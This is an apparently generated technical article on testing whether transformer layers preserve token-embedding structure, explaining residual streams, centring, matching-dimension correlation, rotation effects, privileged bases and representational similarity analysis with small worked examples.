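# Testing whether transformer layers preserve token embedding structure: RSA, CKA, SVCCA and learned linear maps

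## Token embeddings, hidden states and how they are lined up for comparison

A transformer language model represents text as vectors, which are lists of numbers. It takes a starting vector for each word or word fragment from a lookup table, revises that vector in a series of layers, and uses the final version to predict what comes next. The starting vectors have a visible organisation. In GPT-2 medium, which OpenAI released in 2019, the nearest neighbours of "Nissan" include "Mazda", "Hyundai" and "Toyota", and those of "2018" are other years (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025, *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*). Researchers use statistics called representational similarity measures to try to determine whether the vectors halfway through a model still have that organisation.

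Much interpretability work assumes that a hidden state still represents the word it started from. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, criticized diagrams that draw attention as lines between words, because attention after the first layer connects hidden states that each already mix several words. They made a similar complaint about training classifiers on hidden states to detect a word's properties without checking how far each hidden state still represents that word.

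### From vocabulary index to hidden state

A program called a tokeniser splits text into tokens, each an entry in a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with its entry number. The model's embedding table $E$ has $V$ rows, one per vocabulary entry, and $d$ columns, where $d$ is the model's width and each column is a dimension. If "bank" is entry 9,000, its token embedding is row 9,000 of $E$. Training sets the numbers in the table along with all the other weights. The row then stays fixed, so "bank" gets the same $d$ numbers in "river bank" as in "bank loan".

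GPT-2 small has 50,257 vocabulary entries and vectors of 768 numbers, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). Its embedding table therefore holds about 38.6 million numbers, nearly a third of the model's 124 million parameters. Tables in current open-weight models are much bigger. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (Kadav, Flores and colleagues, 2026) gives 248,320 rows of width 2,560 for Qwen3.5-4B, or about 636 million numbers. That count is for the output matrix, which turns the last vector into one score per vocabulary entry, and it includes reserved and padding rows.

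A token's embedding is always its row in the input matrix. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for output ("tied" embeddings). Other models learn two separate matrices, so it matters which one a study compares with the layers. In the untied Llama 3 models that Lee and colleagues examined, the output matrices had much the same geometry across sibling models, but the input matrices did not.

The embedding table contains no information about word order. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token embedding, taken from a second table of 1,024 vectors that are also 768 numbers long. BERT, a slightly older model that appears in much of the early work, adds a position vector and a segment vector, which marks whether the token is in the first or second passage of the input. Many later models add nothing to the token embedding. In the models that *Curved Inference* (2025) describes, the first vector is the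 token's row of $E$. Position enters inside attention through rotary position embedding, which rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle that depends on each token's position.

From here on the model only adds. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream: the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Write $h^{\ell}_t$ for the vector at position $t$ after $\ell$ layers. *Topological Steering* (2026) sets out the standard layer as two additions:

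$$\tilde h^{\ell}_t = h^{\ell}_t + \mathrm{Attn}\big(\mathrm{LN}(h^{\ell}_{1:T})\big)_t, \qquad h^{\ell+1}_t = \tilde h^{\ell}_t + \mathrm{MLP}\big(\mathrm{LN}(\tilde h^{\ell}_t)\big)$$

The attention part (Attn) takes in vectors from other positions as well as the token's own. In a model like GPT-2, those other positions are all earlier ones. This is how "river" affects the vector for "bank". The feed-forward part (MLP) works on one position at a time. The vector $h^{\ell}_t$ is the hidden state of token $t$ after layer $\ell$.

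LN is layer normalisation, which brings vectors to a standard scale. It subtracts the mean of a vector's $d$ entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned linear transformation. Its position in the formula determines whether the running total itself is rescaled. The original 2017 Transformer normalised after every addition, which rescaled the running total each time. Most modern models instead normalise a copy of the running total on the way into each part, which leaves an "uninterrupted additive path" through the model, as *Hierarchical Residuals* (2026) puts it. GPT-2 uses the newer arrangement and BERT the older one.

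For GPT-2 small, with its twelve layers of two additions each, the hidden state of "bank" after layer 6 is

$$h^{6} = e + p + u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_{12}$$

where $e$ is the token embedding, $p$ the position vector and each $u$ the output of one attention or feed-forward part. So the embedding is literally a term in the sum. One might think that this settles the matter, and it doesn't, for two reasons.

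The first is size. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out that even an update at right angles to the stream increases its squared length, so the stream tends to grow longer with depth. For illustration, if we ignore $p$ and assume that each layer adds two updates, and that the embedding and all the updates have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, the embedding makes up 1/13 of the squared length after layer 6 and 1/25 after layer 12.

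Layers may also remove what is already in the stream. Elhage and colleagues found feed-forward neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights, which would subtract from the stream what the neuron responds to. They offered this only as a hint of deletion, and noted that such a neuron might delete only under some conditions. Either way, having $e$ as a term in the sum guarantees very little about the sum.

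Some of the newest models no longer keep a plain running total. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model of 61 layers and width 7,168 that carries four parallel streams and mixes them at every step. Kimi K3 has 93 layers of the same width. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) explains how Kimi K3 replaces the fixed sum with a learned weighting over the input embedding and summaries of earlier blocks of layers, so the embedding remains separately available at any depth. For such models "the hidden state at layer 30" is ambiguous, and researchers have to specify which vector they used. In DeepSeek's design the obvious candidate is the single vector of 7,168 numbers that goes into the layer.

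### The matrices X and Y

Comparing the embedding table with a layer requires two matrices built from the same $n$ tokens. Row $i$ of $X$ is the token embedding of token $i$, and row $i$ of $Y$ is its hidden state at the chosen layer. Within one model, both matrices have $n$ rows and $d$ columns. The comparison depends on how the rows are paired, so shuffling the rows of $Y$ destroys any relation between the two matrices, even though it doesn't change the statistics of either one.

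Published comparisons do not all use the same $X$. Here, $X$ holds rows of the token embedding table, without position vectors. Brunner and colleagues use "input embedding" to mean BERT's sum of token, segment and position vectors, so the same word has different input vectors at different places in a passage.

The last step is centring, which means subtracting each column's mean from every entry in that column. In a made-up table with four tokens and two dimensions, where the column means are 6 and 3, centring subtracts 6 from each entry in the first column and 3 from each entry in the second.

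| Token | Embedding | After centring |
|---|---|---|
| bank | (8, 4) | (2, 1) |
| loan | (7, 5) | (1, 2) |
| seven | (5, 1) | (−1, −2) |
| eight | (4, 2) | (−2, −1) |

Before centring, all four vectors point in broadly the same direction because they share the offset (6, 3). This offset doesn't distinguish the tokens, but it would dominate any calculation that uses dot products (sums of the products of matching entries). After centring, the two money words lie on one side of the origin and the two numbers on the other. From here on, $X$ and $Y$ are the centred matrices.

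Centring and layer normalisation both subtract a mean, but centring takes the mean of each column across tokens, so its result depends on which tokens are in the sample. Layer normalisation takes the mean of each row, which is a single token's vector. For example, the vector (8, 4) has a mean of 6, so it becomes (2, −2) before rescaling. A model that applies layer normalisation has therefore not centred its vectors across tokens.

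### Variance, correlation and principal components

The variance of a dimension is the average squared entry in its centred column, and it measures how widely the tokens spread along that dimension. In the example, the first column has variance (4 + 1 + 1 + 4) / 4 = 2.5, and so does the second. Covariance measures whether two columns rise and fall together. It is the average product of their centred entries, here (2 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 4 = 2. Covariance depends on the units, since doubling one column's entries doubles the covariance. Correlation removes that dependence by dividing the covariance by the square roots of the two variances, which gives 2 / 2.5 = 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1.

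A correlation of 0.8 means that the two dimensions largely repeat each other, and principal component analysis exploits this repetition. It finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first, and so on until there are as many directions as dimensions. In the example, the first principal component is the diagonal on which both coordinates increase equally, so it combines the two original columns. The variance is 4.5 along this diagonal and 0.5 along the other. The first component therefore holds 90 per cent of the total variance, and it is also the direction that separates money words from numbers.

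It is not entirely clear how unevenly a real embedding table spreads across its dimensions. Elhage and colleagues report, in a footnote that gives no figures, that token embeddings in wide models are concentrated in a relatively small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves room for the layers to add other information. Lee and colleagues took the 1,200 nearest neighbours of a token and counted the principal components needed to cover 95 per cent of their variance. For "police" in GPT-2 medium, whose vectors have 1,024 entries, the count was 577, compared with about 605 around random vectors. The two findings can both hold, since the first concerns whole tables in wide models and the second concerns small regions in a narrower model, with a demanding variance threshold. Still, the first few components of $X$ may not contain all the structure there is to preserve.

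### One row per occurrence, or one per type

"Bank" is one entry in the vocabulary, or token type, but it may appear hundreds of times in a text. Each appearance is an occurrence. The rows can therefore represent either token types or occurrences.

The direct method is to use one row per token occurrence. Brunner and colleagues ran 408 examples from a paraphrase dataset through BERT and took a pair of vectors for each of the 21,723 tokens in them. If $X$ contains only rows from the embedding table, many of its rows are identical, because all occurrences of a type share one table row. Suppose "bank" occurs twice in the toy text and the other three words once each. $X$ then has five rows, two of them identical, and the column means move from (6, 3) to (6.4, 3.2), towards the row for "bank". In real text, the most common words and punctuation marks likewise shift the means towards their own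 rows. A longer text does not necessarily add distinct rows, since a sample with 500 types has at most 500 distinct rows in $X$, whatever its length.

The rows of $Y$ for the same token, by contrast, differ with context. For example, the hidden state of "bank" might be (9, 1) after "river" and (5, 7) before "loan". A function of the embedding alone cannot return both, because it gets the same input each time. This limit affects every score discussed in later sections.

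The alternative is to use one row per type, averaging the hidden states of all occurrences of "bank" and pairing the average, here (7, 4), with the single row for "bank" in the embedding table. Each type then counts once, whether common or rare. Averaging also removes much of the effect of individual contexts, provided the contexts are varied. In a model like GPT-2, averaging and then centring also removes most of the position vector at the input if every type occurs at a similar spread of positions, because the average position vector is then about the same for all types.

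Averaging also has drawbacks. If a type occurs only once in the sample, its average is a single hidden state, which still reflects that one context. For a word with two senses, the mean may be a vector that the model never produces in any sentence. The table also has rows that do not belong in $X$ because they have no hidden states to pair with. *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026) describes a GPT-2 whose table was padded from 50,257 to 50,304 rows to allow faster hardware routines. The 47 extra rows are never trained. Lee and colleagues suspect that some real entries, such as "_SolidGoldMagikarp", are similar. These are in the vocabulary but apparently not in the training text, so their embeddings are probably still close to their random initial values.

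With the rows fixed, whether $Y$ preserves the structure of $X$ depends on how structure is defined. Structure could mean which tokens lie close together, or whether some matrix can turn the hidden states back into embeddings. A layer can preserve one without the other. For example, stretching a single direction by a factor of 100 distorts the distances between tokens but leaves every embedding recoverable. The most literal definition requires each column of $Y$ to track the same column of $X$, which assumes that the structure has stayed in the same coordinates.

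## Correlating matching dimensions, and what a change of basis does to it

The literal test works through the two matrices one column at a time. It correlates column 1 of $X$ with column 1 of $Y$ across the $n$ tokens, then column 2 with column 2, and so on, and averages the $d$ results:

$$m(X,Y) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\mathrm{corr}\big(X_{:j},\,Y_{:j}\big)$$

A score of 1 means that every dimension of the hidden state rises and falls exactly with the same-numbered dimension of the token embedding. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) uses a version of this test. It correlates each dimension of the residual stream at one layer with the same dimension at another, for every pair of layers, treating the points before attention and before the feed-forward part as separate layers.

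### A perfect copy that scores zero

Put four tokens at the corners of a square, and suppose that a layer turns the square by 90 degrees.

| Token | Embedding | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| B | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| C | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| D | (1, −1) | (1, 1) |

Neighbouring corners are 2 apart before and after the turn, and opposite corners are 2√2 apart, so every token keeps the same distances to the others. But multiplying the two first columns entry by entry gives −1, 1, −1 and 1, which add up to zero. The second columns give 1, −1, 1 and −1, which also add up to zero, so both matching correlations are zero. After a turn of 180 degrees, both correlations would be −1, and the distances would still be unchanged.

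The same thing happens in any number of dimensions. Let $Q$ be a rotation, meaning a $d \times d$ matrix with $Q^{\mathsf T}Q = I$ (strictly, this condition also admits reflections), and let $Y = XQ$. Column $j$ of $Y$ is then a mixture of all the columns of $X$, with weights from column $j$ of $Q$. If the dimensions of $X$ are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the only part of the mixture that correlates with column $j$ of $X$ is that column's own share, $Q_{jj}$. The score is therefore the average of the diagonal entries of $Q$:

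$$m(X, XQ) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} Q_{jj} = \frac{\mathrm{trace}(Q)}{d}$$

For a random rotation at $d = 768$, the width of GPT-2 small, each diagonal entry has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{768}$, or about 0.036. The signs are random, so the entries mostly cancel, and their average is typically about $1/768$, or 0.0013. If we instead shuffle the rows of $Y$ across 1,000 tokens, the score is also about 0.001, so the test can't distinguish a perfect rotated copy from unrelated data.

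The dimensions of real embeddings are correlated with each other, which affects the individual matching correlations more than their average. In the earlier table of "bank", "loan", "seven" and "eight", the two dimensions correlate at 0.8. Rotating the table by 90 degrees gives matching correlations of −0.8 and 0.8, which average to zero. If all the embeddings lie along one line, every matching correlation after a random rotation is 1 or −1, but at 768 dimensions the average is still only about 0.036. Averaging absolute values would remove the cancellation, but embeddings along a line would then get a perfect score, and the square would still score zero.

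Another possible fix is to find the best pairing of dimensions, so that dimension 5 of one matrix may match dimension 300 of the other. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) describes earlier work by Li and colleagues, who searched for the pairing of neurons between two networks that maximised the total correlation. This works when the dimensions have only been reordered, but not when a rotation spreads each old dimension over all the new ones, because then no single new dimension matches any old one well.

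### Four claims about a layer

"The layer preserves the structure of the embeddings" can mean at least four things. The table lists them from strongest to weakest, in the idealised case where the relation is exact. Each claim implies the ones below it.

| Claim | Relation between the matrices | Changes that must leave the score alone |
|---|---|---|
| Same coordinates | $Y = cX$ | One overall scale factor |
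| Same geometry | $Y = cXQ$ | Overall scale, rotations and reflections |
| Linearly recoverable | $Y = XA$, with $A$ invertible | Any invertible linear map |
| Merely distinguishable | $Y = f(X)$, with $f$ one-to-one | Any one-to-one function |

If the data has one row per token occurrence, context prevents $Y$ from being a function of $X$, so the third claim must be stated in the other direction, as $X = YB$ for some matrix $B$.

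Matching correlations only partly fit the first row. Correlation ignores the scale of each column, so a layer that stretches dimension 1 by a factor of 100 still scores 1, even though the distances between tokens change. The test is therefore too lenient about stretching, and even a perfect score does not establish the second claim. It is also too strict about rotation, which can lower the score without changing those distances.

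Kornblith and colleagues point out that a measure invariant to both rotation and separate rescaling of each dimension is invariant to every invertible linear map. This is because any invertible matrix can be written as a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation.

Kornblith and colleagues argue for the second row of the table. A decent argument for the third, which they credit to Raghu and colleagues, is that multiplying a layer's output by an invertible matrix $A$ and the next layer's weights by $A^{-1}$ doesn't change what the network computes, so a measure of similarity shouldn't depend on $A$. Kornblith and colleagues reply that scale carries information. Networks that start from different random weights develop similar large principal components, and distances between examples depend mainly on those components. A measure that is invariant to all invertible maps counts agreement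 in the tiny components as much as agreement in the large ones. They also prove that such a measure stops working when the vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are examples. With 500 tokens and 768 dimensions, for instance, some linear map will generally turn any set of hidden states into any other, so all layers get the same score.

For token embeddings, the claim about geometry matters if one wants to know whether "Nissan" is still near "Mazda". If one only wants to know whether a later layer could recover the original token with a single matrix, linear recovery is enough, and the stretching doesn't prevent it.

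### Why distinguishable tokens prove little

The fourth claim requires only that different inputs have different hidden states. In *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in decoder-only models such as GPT-2, any two different prompts give different hidden states at the last token, with probability 1 over the random starting weights. They also proved that this remains true after training by gradient descent.

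The proof concerns the squared distance between the hidden states of two fixed prompts, as a function of the model's weights. If the model's components are real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness), this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with zero volume. One choice of weights that gives a nonzero distance rules out the first case. If the prompts differ in their last token, switching off the layers gives such an example, because the last hidden state is then just embedding plus position. If they differ earlier, one attention head can copy information from the first place where they differ. Random starting weights therefore avoid this zero-volume set with probability 1, and a gradient step cannot map a region with positive volume onto a set with zero volume.

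Nikolaou and colleagues also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no collisions. They say collisions could still occur if someone gave two vocabulary entries identical embeddings, rounded values to only a few digits, or used activation functions that are not smooth.

The theorem is so strong that distinguishability is a poor test of preserved structure. It already holds at initialisation, so a model with random weights, which has learned nothing about words, passes the test just as a trained one does. The theorem also doesn't limit how the hidden states are arranged. A layer could scatter the money words among the numbers at random and still keep every state distinct. The recovery algorithm in the same work shows how little distinctness has to do with geometry, because it needs the model itself as a decoder. It reconstructs a text from left to right by trying candidate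 tokens at each position, running the model on each and checking which one reproduces the observed hidden state.

Mutual information, a general measure of how much one variable reveals about another, has the same problem because invertible transformations don't change it. Kornblith and colleagues reject it as a similarity measure for this reason, giving the example of fully invertible networks, where the mutual information between any two layers equals the information in the input. The injectivity result has a similar consequence for transformers. If each hidden state determines the prompt up to that point, it also determines the current token, so the mutual information between token and hidden state is at its maximum, and therefore the same, at every such layer.

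### What a low score still says within one model

A transformer layer normally builds on its input, though a rotation like the one in the example is possible. The skip connection carries the running total past each attention or feed-forward part, so the value in dimension 5 stays there unless the layer changes it. This gives all layers of one model a shared set of coordinates, which two separately trained models do not have. A low matching score within one model is therefore more informative than the rotated square suggests.

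In the earlier illustration for GPT-2 small, the embedding makes up 1/13 of the hidden state's squared length after layer 6 and 1/25 after layer 12. The cosine between the embedding and the hidden state, meaning their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, is then $1/\sqrt{13} \approx 0.28$ after layer 6 and 0.2 after layer 12. If the updates are also uncorrelated with the embedding in every dimension, and the dimensions have equal variances, the matching correlations have the same values. An embedding that remains intact but diluted would therefore score 0.2 at the last layer, which is more than a hundred times the score for a random rotation.

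Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Tracing Representation Progression*, used cosine similarity to test whether layers share coordinates. They trained DeiT-S, a vision transformer with 384-dimensional vectors, on two image datasets. At each layer they took the vector of the class token, an extra token used to classify the image, subtracted the mean over all images and computed the cosine with the same image's vector at the last layer. The average cosine changed across layers in much the same way as centered kernel alignment (CKA). A rotation between layers would lower the cosine but leave CKA unchanged, so they concluded that there is little or no rotation, and attributed this to the skip connections.

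Jiang and colleagues backed this up with two nine-layer networks without attention, trained on handwritten digits. CKA agreed with how well the final classifier performed when applied to each layer in the network with skip connections, but not in the one without them. They explain the disagreement by rotation.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to token embeddings. The experiment compared layers of a vision model with its last layer, and it had no equivalent of $X$ because the class token has the same input vector for every image. Agreement between the two curves is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because a slow rotation spread over twelve layers would also make cosine rise towards the last layer. The size of any gap between the curves therefore matters more than their shape. Jiang and colleagues also found that vectors from layers far apart were almost orthogonal, and this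 is the relevant case when comparing the embedding table with a late layer.

### Cosine needs the same shared basis

Cosine looks like a geometric measure, and among vectors from the same layer it is one: rotate them all together and no angle changes. Between a token's embedding $x_i$ and its hidden state $y_i$, it is

$$\cos(x_i, y_i) = \frac{\sum_{j} x_{ij}\,y_{ij}}{\lVert x_i\rVert\,\lVert y_i\rVert}$$

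The sum multiplies matching entries, as the matching-dimension test does, so both measures use the same $n \times d$ table of products $x_{ij}y_{ij}$. Cosine adds the products along the rows, one token at a time, and matching correlation adds them down the columns, one dimension at a time. If we rotate $Y$ alone, both measures no longer reliably detect the structure that the rotation preserves. In the square example, every token has a cosine of zero with its rotated copy.

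*Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (Conti, Astruc and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of cosine on real token embeddings. The study took a 12-layer BERT further trained on film reviews and found the row of the embedding table nearest to a token's hidden state at each layer. For "ashamed" in one review, the nearest row was "ashamed" through layer 9, with "shame" and "embarrassed" usually close behind. At layer 10, the separator token that marks the end of a passage came first and "ashamed" second. At layers 11 and 12, "ashamed" was no longer in the top five. At the last layer, dozens of positions in the review had "scenery" as their nearest entry.

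In this example, which covers only one word in one review, the hits are stronger evidence than the misses. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 entries, so if layer 9 had rotated the space at random, the right word would come first about once in 30,000 tries. The hits therefore show that this token's embedding was still recognisable in its original coordinates. The misses at layers 11 and 12 could mean that the model had discarded the word, moved it into other directions or masked it with a large component common to many tokens. The repeated "scenery" suggests the last of these.

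In their other experiment, Conti and colleagues tested how a small change in the input affects later layers. In each of 500 reviews, they replaced a token with its nearest neighbour in the embedding table, kept the five replacements that changed the input least, and measured the distance between the original and altered hidden states at each layer. The distance grew with depth except at the last layer, an exception they attributed to the training on reviews. Because the experiment compares two hidden states from the same layer, that layer doesn't need to share coordinates with the embedding table. The result shows that near neighbours at the input move apart, but not whether the original arrangement of the tokens survives.

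### Whether the axes themselves mean anything

Rotating $X$ and $Y$ together leaves all the cosines between them unchanged, but it can greatly change the matching correlations. Suppose $X$ has two uncorrelated dimensions with variances 100 and 1, and the layer keeps the first exactly and replaces the second with unrelated noise of variance 1. The matching correlations are 1 and 0, so the score is 0.5. If we rotate both matrices by 45 degrees, each new dimension is an equal mixture of the two old ones. The shared high-variance dimension dominates both mixtures, so both matching correlations are 100/101 and the score rises to 0.99, even though the layer did the same thing.

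So the matching-dimension test requires a shared basis and a reason to care about these particular axes, but in theory there is no such reason. *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023) describes how to change the axes by multiplying the embedding table and everything that a layer writes by $Q$, and applying the reverse rotation wherever a layer or the output matrix reads. If the normalisation step does not depend on the axes, each input still produces the same output as before. Elhage and colleagues had called this the absence of a privileged basis, meaning that there is no more reason for a single coordinate of the residual stream to be special than for any other direction.

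In practice, some coordinates behave differently from the rest. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, started from a report that a few dimensions in large models, called outlier dimensions, take values up to 20 times larger than any other. In their own model of 200 million parameters, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 dimensions showed such extreme values at a typical layer. They also used a more general test based on kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are. If information lies in random directions, the entries of a hidden state should look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, and it fell to almost exactly 3 when they applied a random rotation to the same vectors.

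They then tested possible causes. Layer normalisation treats the axes slightly unequally, but a version that doesn't gave tails at least as heavy. To test whether rounding error was responsible, they rotated a trained model's weights, and its loss barely changed. They also trained models that passed information through a rotated residual stream, and these performed as well as the ordinary one. In these models, the stream had a kurtosis of about 3, but the heavy tails reappeared in the coordinates in which the layers computed.

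The remaining possible cause was Adam, the standard training algorithm for language models, which scales the update of each weight separately and so depends on the axes in which the weights are written. Elhage and colleagues only tentatively identified it as the cause. A follow-up, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, gives more direct evidence, though from a very small model of 12 million parameters. It reproduced the outliers and found that they disappeared when plain stochastic gradient descent replaced Adam.

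Later work also finds that Adam is sensitive to the axes. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) reports that rotating a problem changed the matrix that Adam fitted by about a third of its size, but left the result of gradient descent the same up to rounding. Swapping dimensions or flipping their signs did not change Adam's result. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024), Adam trained a transformer of 124 million parameters less well after a random rotation of all its weights together. This is compatible with the finding of Elhage and colleagues that their rotated models trained normally, because they rotated only the residual stream. Rotating the whole parameter space mixes weights from unrelated parts of the model.

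The matching-dimension test is useless for comparing models with each other, because their coordinates aren't comparable even when the basis is partly privileged. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small open model, trained from different random starts. It found that their residual streams appeared to differ, to a first approximation, by a random rotation.

There is evidence that directions within a model rotate with depth despite the skip connections. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) tracked the main direction representing a concept through the layers in which the model assembles it. Over 493 concept-model combinations, the cosine between the directions at the start and end of those layers averaged 0.285, and it was below 0.5 in 91.5 per cent of cases. Token embeddings may well be more stable than these concept directions, which the layers are still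 building. The average is also far above what a random rotation would give at these widths, but it is still hard to reconcile with the claim of little or no rotation.

*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) cites two more direct measurements. Bhattacharya and Kolli split each step between layers into the best-fitting rotation and a remainder. Fernando and Guitchounts found that rotation dominates in the early layers and fades in the late ones, which complicates any comparison that starts from the embedding table. A skip connection doesn't prevent rotation. If a layer receives $x$ and adds $xQ - x$, where $Q$ is a rotation, the stream then holds exactly $xQ$, so a rotated copy has replaced the original even though the layer only added to it.

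## Comparing distances between tokens: representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids the coordinate problem by comparing distances, which a rotation leaves unchanged. For every pair of tokens, it compares the distance between their embeddings with the distance between their hidden states. The score is high if pairs that are far apart in one space are also far apart in the other.

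The method comes from neuroscience, where the coordinate problem is worse than it is inside a transformer because nobody knows which unit of a computer model of vision corresponds to which cell or patch of cortex. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), by Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues, proposed a way to compare such models with brain recordings without matching individual units. Each system is described by a table of dissimilarities between its responses to the same stimuli, so tables from a brain and a model have the same rows and columns. In a language model, the tokens serve as the stimuli.

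### From two matrices to one score

Choose $n$ tokens and build $X$ and $Y$ as before. Compute the distance between every two rows of $X$, which gives an $n \times n$ table, and do the same for $Y$. Each table is symmetric, with zeros on the diagonal, so keep only the entries above the diagonal. Write them out as two lists in the same order and correlate the lists:

$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y) = \mathrm{corr}\big(\{\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert\}_{i<j},\ \{\lVert y_i - y_j\rVert\}_{i<j}\big)$$

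Each list has $n(n-1)/2$ entries, or about 1.26 billion for GPT-2's full vocabulary, so using a sample of tokens is usually more practical.

In this example, four tokens have embeddings A (0, 0), B (1, 0), C (0, 2) and D (3, 3). One hypothetical layer rotates these embeddings by 90 degrees and triples their lengths. A second layer moves only D, to (0, 1).

| Pair | Distance between embeddings | After rotating and tripling | After moving D |
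|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| A–C | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| B–C | 2.24 | 6.71 | 2.24 |
| C–D | 3.16 | 9.49 | 1 |
| B–D | 3.61 | 10.82 | 1.41 |
| A–D | 4.24 | 12.73 | 1 |

A layer that rotates the embeddings and triples their length multiplies every distance between tokens by three, so the order of the pairs stays the same and the rank correlation is 1. For the same layer, the matching-dimension test gives correlations of −0.63 and 0.63, which average to zero.

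For the second layer, we rank the distances from smallest to largest. The embedding distances rank 1 to 6 in table order. After the move, three pairs tie at distance 1 and share the average of the first three ranks, so the ranks are 2, 5, 6, 2, 4 and 2. The correlation between the two sets of ranks is −0.21, even though only one token moved, because half of the six distances involve that token.

*NeuroRA*, a Python toolbox for this kind of analysis, leaves out the diagonal because its zeros make the correlation deceptively high. In the example with D moved, the Pearson correlation between the distances is −0.28, but it rises to 0.54 if we correlate the complete tables, including the diagonal.

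### Which distance, and which correlation

*A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) lists Euclidean, correlation and Mahalanobis distance as popular choices. Work on language models often uses cosine distance. These distances ignore different changes to the token vectors, so the choice of distance determines which of the four claims about a layer the score can support.

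| Distance between two tokens | Changes that leave it alone | Changes that can alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | Rotating all vectors; adding the same vector to all | Stretching one direction |
| Cosine (1 minus the cosine) | Rotating all vectors; changing the length of any single vector | Stretching; adding the same vector to all |
| Correlation (1 minus the correlation of the two vectors' entries) | Changing the length of any single vector; adding one number to all its entries | Stretching; adding the same vector to all; rotation |
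| Mahalanobis, using the tokens' own covariance | Any invertible linear map; adding the same vector to all | Most non-linear changes |

Euclidean distance fits the claim about geometry best. A change of overall scale multiplies every distance by the same factor, which doesn't change the correlation. But a rank correlation can stay high despite heavy distortion. Stretching the first dimension of the four-token example a hundredfold only lowers the score to 0.89.

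Centring the vectors can change their cosine similarity but not their Euclidean distance. In the earlier toy table, the cosine between "bank" and "seven" goes from 0.96 to −0.8 after centring, while their Euclidean distance stays at 4.24. Cosine also ignores vector length, which is useful if length mostly reflects something like word frequency but harmful if length is part of the structure being studied. A few dimensions with very large values can also dominate cosine similarity.

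Correlation distance has a less obvious weakness: it can change when the vectors are rotated. It subtracts the mean of each vector's own entries, which removes the component along the direction in which all coordinates are equal, and rotation changes that component. The centred vectors for "bank" and "loan" are (2, 1) and (1, 2), and their entries correlate at −1. If we rotate both by 90 degrees, they become (−1, 2) and (−2, 1), which correlate at 1. Their correlation distance falls from its maximum to zero, although their cosine stays at 0.8. With 768 dimensions, the effect is normally tiny because the measure discards only one direction.

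In neuroscience, Mahalanobis distance is Euclidean distance after a linear transformation that equalises measurement noise across directions. Hidden states have no measurement noise, so the natural substitute is the covariance of the tokens themselves. Using this covariance gives every direction equal variance and makes the RSA score invariant to all invertible linear maps. Like the measures that Kornblith and colleagues criticise, the score therefore fails when there are fewer tokens than dimensions. All pairs of tokens are then generally equally far apart, and distances that don't vary can't be correlated between layers.

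Researchers also have to choose how to correlate the two sets of distances. Pearson correlation gives a perfect score only if one set is a straight-line function of the other. Rank correlation requires only that the distances be in the same order, so it gives the same result for distances and squared distances. Nili and colleagues recommend ranks, partly because brain scans may distort distances in unknown ways. That reason doesn't apply to hidden states, which researchers can read exactly, so Pearson is easier to defend here than in neuroscience.

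With one row per occurrence, $X$ also produces tied distances, because all pairs of occurrences of the same word are at distance zero. For tables with many ties, Nili and colleagues prefer a version of Kendall's rank correlation that counts how many pairs of distances have the same order in both tables. In their simulations, crude models with tied distances scored higher than the true model under the more common Spearman correlation. The Kendall version takes much longer to compute, and they consider Spearman a good alternative when there are no ties.

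Correlating tables of dot products instead of distances leads to centered kernel alignment, which has become the more common measure for neural networks.

### An early result on BERT

Abnar, Beinborn and colleagues (2019) used RSA to compare layers of several language models in *Blackbox meets blackbox*. They cite Laakso and Cottrell (2000) for the idea of comparing networks through their internal similarities. Their text was a chapter of *Harry Potter*, split into four blocks of about 1,400 to 1,850 words. They computed cosines between the vectors within each layer, then compared layers by the Pearson correlation between their cosines. Two of the models were built from LSTMs, an older design that processes text one word at a time. The correlation between the first and last layers was about 0.75 in one and 0.80 in the other, but about 0.35 in BERT.

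Abnar and colleagues point out that BERT has twelve layers and the LSTM models have two, so BERT's first and last layers are further apart. They also varied how much preceding text the models received, from none to several sentences, and the score between the first and last layers hardly changed. So BERT's low score probably doesn't come from the last layer mixing in more of the preceding text. But their comparison starts after the first layer, so it leaves out any changes that layer made to the token embeddings.

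RSA is very sensitive to dilution, so a score of 0.35 can also occur when the layers haven't rearranged the tokens. In the earlier illustration for GPT-2 small, the embedding is intact but diluted, and the matching correlations after layer 6 are about 0.28. If the embeddings point in random directions and the updates vary at random from token to token, the correlation between the two tables of squared distances is only about 0.08. It is this low because a squared distance is a sum of squared differences, and if two normally distributed quantities correlate at 0.28, their squares correlate at 0.28².

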